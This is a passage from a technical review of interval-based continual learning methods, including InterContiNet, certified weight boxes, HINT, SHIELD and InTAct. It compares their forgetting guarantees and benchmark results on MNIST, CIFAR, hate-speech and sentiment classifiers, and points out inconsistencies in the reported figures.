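- **Classes accumulate** (class-incremental). The network chooses among all ten digits, again without knowing the task.

Random guessing scores 50% in the first two settings and 10% in the third. When classes accumulate, a score near 20% usually means that the network has forgotten everything except the last task, because classifying only the last of the five pairs correctly gives 20%.

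### Staying inside the box

If every network in a weight box classifies at least 90% of the old examples correctly, so does any network that further training produces inside the box, whatever data, loss function or algorithm that training uses. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues include this independence in their definition of a safe update, which requires the performance limit on the old task to hold for every possible new dataset, including one chosen by an attacker. The definition doesn't require the network to learn the new task, so leaving the network unchanged also satisfies it.

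Protecting several old tasks requires keeping the weights in the overlap of those tasks' boxes. If a weight has the interval [0.3, 0.7] for one task and [0.5, 1.1] for another, the overlap is [0.5, 0.7]. In InterContiNet, each new box lies inside the previous one, so the newest box is the overlap. In both cases, the permitted region can shrink but not grow as tasks are added.

Clamping moves each weight that has left its interval back to the nearer end. This gives the closest point in the box, because squared distance is a sum with one term per weight, and each term can be minimised separately.

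Clamping once at the end protects the old task just as well as clamping after every step, but it can hurt performance on the new one. Suppose the new task requires 2w₁ + w₂ = 1, both weights start at 0, and the box limits w₁ to [−0.1, 0.1] and w₂ to [−1, 1]. Ordinary gradient descent on the squared error ends at (0.4, 0.2). Clamping then gives (0.1, 0.2), so 2w₁ + w₂ is only 0.4. If training clamps after every step, w₁ stops at 0.1 and w₂ keeps rising to 0.8, which solves the new task exactly.

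The guarantee covers only the performance measure in the certificate, so it doesn't limit changes in other behaviour, such as how confident the network is when it makes a mistake. A certified accuracy of 90% also allows later training to destroy the network's ability to recognise a rare class that makes up 10% of the old examples.

### InterContiNet on image benchmarks

In *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, Wołczyk and colleagues compared InterContiNet with methods that use a penalty to discourage forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and memory aware synapses (MAS) estimate how important each weight is to earlier tasks and penalise changes to the important ones. Learning without forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in the network's outputs on images from the new task. None of these methods guarantees that the network will keep its old abilities,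 because a large enough gain on the new task can outweigh any penalty. The comparison left out methods that store old data and methods that reserve parts of the network for each task.

The MNIST network had two hidden layers of 400 neurons, and the CIFAR-10 network was AlexNet. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over five runs. SGD is ordinary gradient descent with no protection against forgetting, and the last row shows training on all tasks at once.

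| Method | MNIST, task known | MNIST, domain changes | MNIST, classes accumulate | CIFAR-10, task known | CIFAR-10, domain changes | CIFAR-10, classes accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 96.27 | 64.58 | 19.01 | 64.74 | 69.22 | 15.56 |
| EWC | 97.01 | 76.90 | 18.90 | 67.33 | 70.26 | 11.83 |
| MAS | 96.52 | 84.41 | 17.38 | 66.20 | 72.54 | 11.79 |
| LwF | 97.03 | 82.76 | 49.37 | 93.03 | 76.97 | 13.89 |
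| InterContiNet | 98.93 | 77.77 | 40.73 | 72.64 | 69.48 | 19.07 |
| All tasks at once | 99.74 | 99.03 | 98.49 | 93.11 | 90.54 | 82.72 |

InterContiNet did best on MNIST when the task was known, although even SGD lost little there. Each task has its own output layer in this setting, and later training does not change it, so its weights need no intervals. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that not having to constrain these weights helps their method. When the domain changed, InterContiNet performed close to EWC and well behind MAS.

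InterContiNet's 40.73% for accumulating classes on MNIST probably reflects poor learning more than forgetting, because the box left too little room to learn new digits. The threshold was 0.8 in this experiment, so the network should keep at least 80% of the accuracy it had on each task just after learning it. If that guarantee held, the average accuracy just after learning each task was at most 40.73/0.8, or about 51%. (The guarantee applies to training images and the score to test images, but accuracy on the two is usually close on MNIST.) SGD, by contrast, learns each new pair of digits but forgets the earlier ones.

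On CIFAR-10 with the task known, InterContiNet scored 8 points higher than SGD and 20 points lower than LwF. The gain over SGD is uncertain because SGD's results had a standard deviation of 8.5 points. The method also guaranteed very little on CIFAR-10, since the threshold was only 0.1. LwF did much better on CIFAR-100 too. Wołczyk and colleagues take this as a reason to study methods that constrain the network's outputs instead of its weights.

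Actual accuracy can be far above the guarantee. In the FashionMNIST experiment, which used changing domains, a threshold of 0.05 guaranteed less than 5% accuracy on the first task, yet actual accuracy on that task stayed above 90% throughout. A threshold of 0.95 raised the guarantee to about 90.5%. With higher thresholds, the network forgot less but learned later tasks less well.

This gap arises because the certificate allows for the worst network in the box, while nothing in particular pushes later training towards that network. The box may also explain only part of the high accuracy. In the same setting, SGD averaged 82.77% over all five tasks. A simple penalty on any change to the weights averaged 92.65%, the same as InterContiNet with its usual threshold of 0.8, so the main benefit of the intervals in this case was the guarantee.

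### Locally invariant domains on image benchmarks

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their boxes in the same three settings. On Split MNIST, they paired odd and even digits at random and averaged over 100 runs of a small convolutional network. They chart the accuracies and certificates without printing the values.

When the task was known, every continual learning method kept its accuracy on old digits while learning new ones. In the other two settings, accuracy fell as tasks accumulated. The new method was competitive with EWC and LwF in those settings and also provided a certificate. When the domain changed, it retained accuracy on the first task better than EWC and LwF did.

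Stored data helped most in the hardest setting, where classes accumulate. There, the method outperformed A-GEM when it could compute new boxes from up to 15,000 stored examples. A-GEM also stores old examples, and uses them to adjust any training step that would raise the average loss on those examples. Stored data made little difference when the task was known, because accuracy was already high.

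For CIFAR-10, they trained a whole ResNet18 on the first task and then, according to the main text, updated only its last linear layer. The earlier layers turn each image into a fixed list of numbers, called features. Interval bounds are exact for a single layer with fixed inputs, so the computed range of each logit is its true range.

Because each class has its own weights, a single network in the box can also have both the lowest logit for the true class and the highest logits for all the others. So if an image fails the check, some network in the box misclassifies it or produces a tie. The only remaining slack comes from averaging over images, since the worst network may differ from one image to another.

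The appendix, however, describes the trained part as an MLP, a network with at least one hidden layer, on top of the ResNet features. The classes then share hidden neurons, so one network may be unable to produce all the worst logits at once. The centre-radius formula also loosens the bounds after the first layer. The exactness argument therefore applies only to the version in the main text.

The task descriptions also differ. The main text mentions five random pairs of classes, while the appendix lists four chosen pairs, each with an animal and a vehicle. CIFAR-10 has only four kinds of vehicle, so a fifth pair of this type is impossible.

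When the domain changed between tasks, the method was consistently more accurate than the baselines, although the accuracy it guaranteed was lower than the accuracy the baselines actually reached. When classes accumulated, every method did poorly overall, but the box preserved performance on the first task much better.

The experiment leaves open whether weight boxes can protect a deep network that has to learn new features. Freezing ResNet18 after the first task by itself prevents forgetting in those layers, but the network must then recognise every later class from features it already has.

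### Fine-tuning on top of language models

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further for a new purpose. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested guarantees for fine-tuning on text classifiers. In these classifiers, a frozen language model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a single linear layer classifies the embedding. They trained this layer to detect hate speech in the Jigsaw comment dataset, computed a box around its weights, and then updated the layer on one of five other hate-speech datasets. They repeated this with embedding models from five organisations.

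The certificate was for macro accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on each class. If 90% of comments are harmless, a classifier that labels every comment harmless has an accuracy of 90% but a macro accuracy of 50%. Macro accuracy therefore makes it easier to notice when an update reduces accuracy on the rarer class.

The updates sometimes gave slightly lower accuracy on the new dataset, and the certificates often guaranteed a substantial part of the original performance on Jigsaw. Since only a linear layer has intervals, the logit ranges are exact here too. The gap between guaranteed and measured performance therefore comes from assuming the worst case and from allowing the worst network to differ for each comment.

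The comparison with EWC is less informative. For hate speech, the baseline was always EWC with M2-BERT embeddings. If a box on another company's embeddings beats this baseline, the reason may be better embeddings. A fair test would compare EWC and the box on the same embeddings.

In a second experiment, they trained a classifier to label English texts as negative, neutral or positive, then updated it on texts in other languages. The classifier kept its performance on English, and the certificates again gave useful lower limits. With embeddings from Gemini, Voyage AI and OpenAI, performance on the new language was similar to the baseline and sometimes better. The baseline was again EWC with Voyage's embeddings only.

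Changing the language model's own weights would change the embeddings and invalidate the certificate. The experiments also test only the labelling of existing texts, so they don't show that a box can preserve the behaviour of a chatbot that generates text.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a publisher could release a model together with a box and let users fine-tune it only within that box. Checking an update would take only two comparisons per weight. But a user who has the weights can ignore the limits, so the box protects against accidental damage but not deliberate removal of safeguards. The researchers also point to guidelines from the US Food and Drug Administration, which allow makers to plan model updates in advance if they can first show that the updates are safe.

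### Intervals and hypernetworks

*HINT* uses a hypernetwork to turn interval embeddings into weight boxes. When the task is known, it generates a separate set of weights for each task. When the task is unknown, it can pick one by entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is. It can also generate a single network for all tasks from the overlap of the embeddings, and the hypernetwork can then be discarded.

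When the task was known, *HINT* reached 90.91% accuracy on Split CIFAR-10 and 79.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 72.64% and 42.0% for InterContiNet. The two methods solve different problems, though, because InterContiNet uses the same weights for every task except in the output layer. The AlexNet in *HINT* also had batch normalisation, which InterContiNet had to leave out.

For accumulating classes, *HINT* reports two different sets of results. One table has 55.37% on Split MNIST and 24.19% on Split CIFAR-10, while another has 78.8% and 72.87%. The higher figures are close to its results for changing domains, 79.29% and 74.01%, so they probably belong to that setting. If so, HINT's advantage over InterContiNet on accumulating classes is about 15 points on Split MNIST and 5 on Split CIFAR-10, not 38 and 54.

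A comparison with an ordinary hypernetwork suggests that the intervals contribute little to accuracy. On Split MNIST with the task known, a hypernetwork without intervals scored 99.79% and *HINT* scored 99.75%. With accumulating classes, the hypernetwork scored 69.48% and *HINT* 55.38%. *HINT* scored higher on Permuted MNIST, where each task rearranges the pixels differently, reaching 94.60% against the hypernetwork's 91.75%. The single network for all tasks reached only about 15% on CIFAR-100.

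In *SHIELD*, Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) put intervals around the input images. The task embeddings are ordinary lists of numbers, and the hypernetwork generates a single value for each weight, so the weights have no intervals. The intervals around the images protect against small changes to them, but only a penalty on changes to the generated weights protects against forgetting.

During training, *SHIELD* also blends pairs of images. If an image makes up a share λ of the blend, its label gets the same share of the loss, and the interval radius shrinks from ε to |2λ − 1|ε. A blend of 75% and 25% has half the usual radius, and an even blend has a radius of zero. Smaller radii keep the bounds tighter where the label is ambiguous.

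On CIFAR-100 with the task known, this version kept 63.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on images, while the best earlier method had 36.6%. On unaltered images the two were almost equal, at 67.45% and 67.2%.

It is unclear how much *SHIELD* forgets, because its reported backward transfer could be a fraction or in percentage points. Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks after learning later ones. On CIFAR-100, it is −0.41 for *SHIELD* and −0.13 for the best earlier method. As a fraction, −0.41 means a loss of 41 points. But on Rotated MNIST, *SHIELD* has a backward transfer of −0.08 and an average accuracy of 98.32%. A loss of 8 points would leave the earlier tasks at 92% or less, so even with only two tasks the average could not exceed 96%. Some of these values may therefore be in percentage points. If the CIFAR-100 value is, the loss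 there is less than half a point.

Krukowski and colleagues also state that an old image stays certified after further training if none of its logits changes by more than half the certified lead. At worst, the true class's logit falls by half the lead and a wrong class's rises by half, which brings them level. But as printed, the condition limits the change only at the original image. Suppose the true class leads by 1 + w·x, where the original input is x = 0 and may vary by 0.1 in either direction. If further training raises w from 0 to 100, the lead at x = 0 is still 1, so the condition holds, but the lead at x = −0.1 falls to −9. The condition would have to hold for every permitted version of the image to guarantee that it stays certified.

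### Intervals around activations

Krukowski, Helm and colleagues (2025), in *InTAct*, moved the intervals from the weights to the activations, the values that neurons pass from layer to layer. They argue that constraining so many weights takes a lot of computation and that bounds become too loose when computed through a whole network. Their method records the range of each activation on old tasks and discourages changes to what a layer computes within those ranges. The ranges exclude the lowest and highest 5% of values, and are widened when a new task needs more space.

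For a linear layer, changing the weights by ΔW and the biases by Δb shifts the output by ΔW·z + Δb, where z is the list of incoming activations. Interval arithmetic gives the exact smallest and largest shift of each output over the recorded ranges of z. Training then penalises the squares of both shifts.

This allows changes that a weight box of useful size would forbid. Suppose an activation always lies in [2, 2.1] on old tasks. Raising its weight by 1 and lowering the bias by 2 shifts the output by at most 0.1. A box that allows both changes must also allow the higher weight with the old bias, which shifts the output by about 2.

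In exchange, the guarantee depends on how small training makes the penalty. For a layer with N outputs and a penalty of strength λ, if the penalty's value is at most ε, no output shifts by more than √(Nε/λ) within the recorded ranges. For 200 outputs, λ = 1 and ε = 0.0002, the limit is 0.2. Training may fail to make the penalty that small. The limit also covers the shift from only one new task, so shifts can add up over a long sequence, whereas a certificate for nested weight boxes doesn't weaken with each new task.

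Krukowski and colleagues apply the method to the classifier at the end of a large frozen image model. Small trainable inputs called prompts adapt the frozen part to each task, but training the prompts can push the features of old images out of the recorded ranges. Another penalty discourages this but cannot rule it out. After the last task on ImageNet-R, a set of artworks and other renderings of objects, 96–97% of the old activation values were still within those ranges.

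In tests with changing domains, adding the method to KA-Prompt, the strongest existing method in the comparison, raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 71.30% to 71.89%. Three other prompt-based methods gained between 4 and 13 points. The researchers attribute the small gain on KA-Prompt to its running average of the classifier's weights, which already limits how fast the classifier changes. With one of the other methods, removing only the interval penalty lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R from 74.23% to 70.75%, so the intervals contributed to the result. But making that penalty stronger also lowered accuracy, because the classifier had less freedom to adapt to new images.
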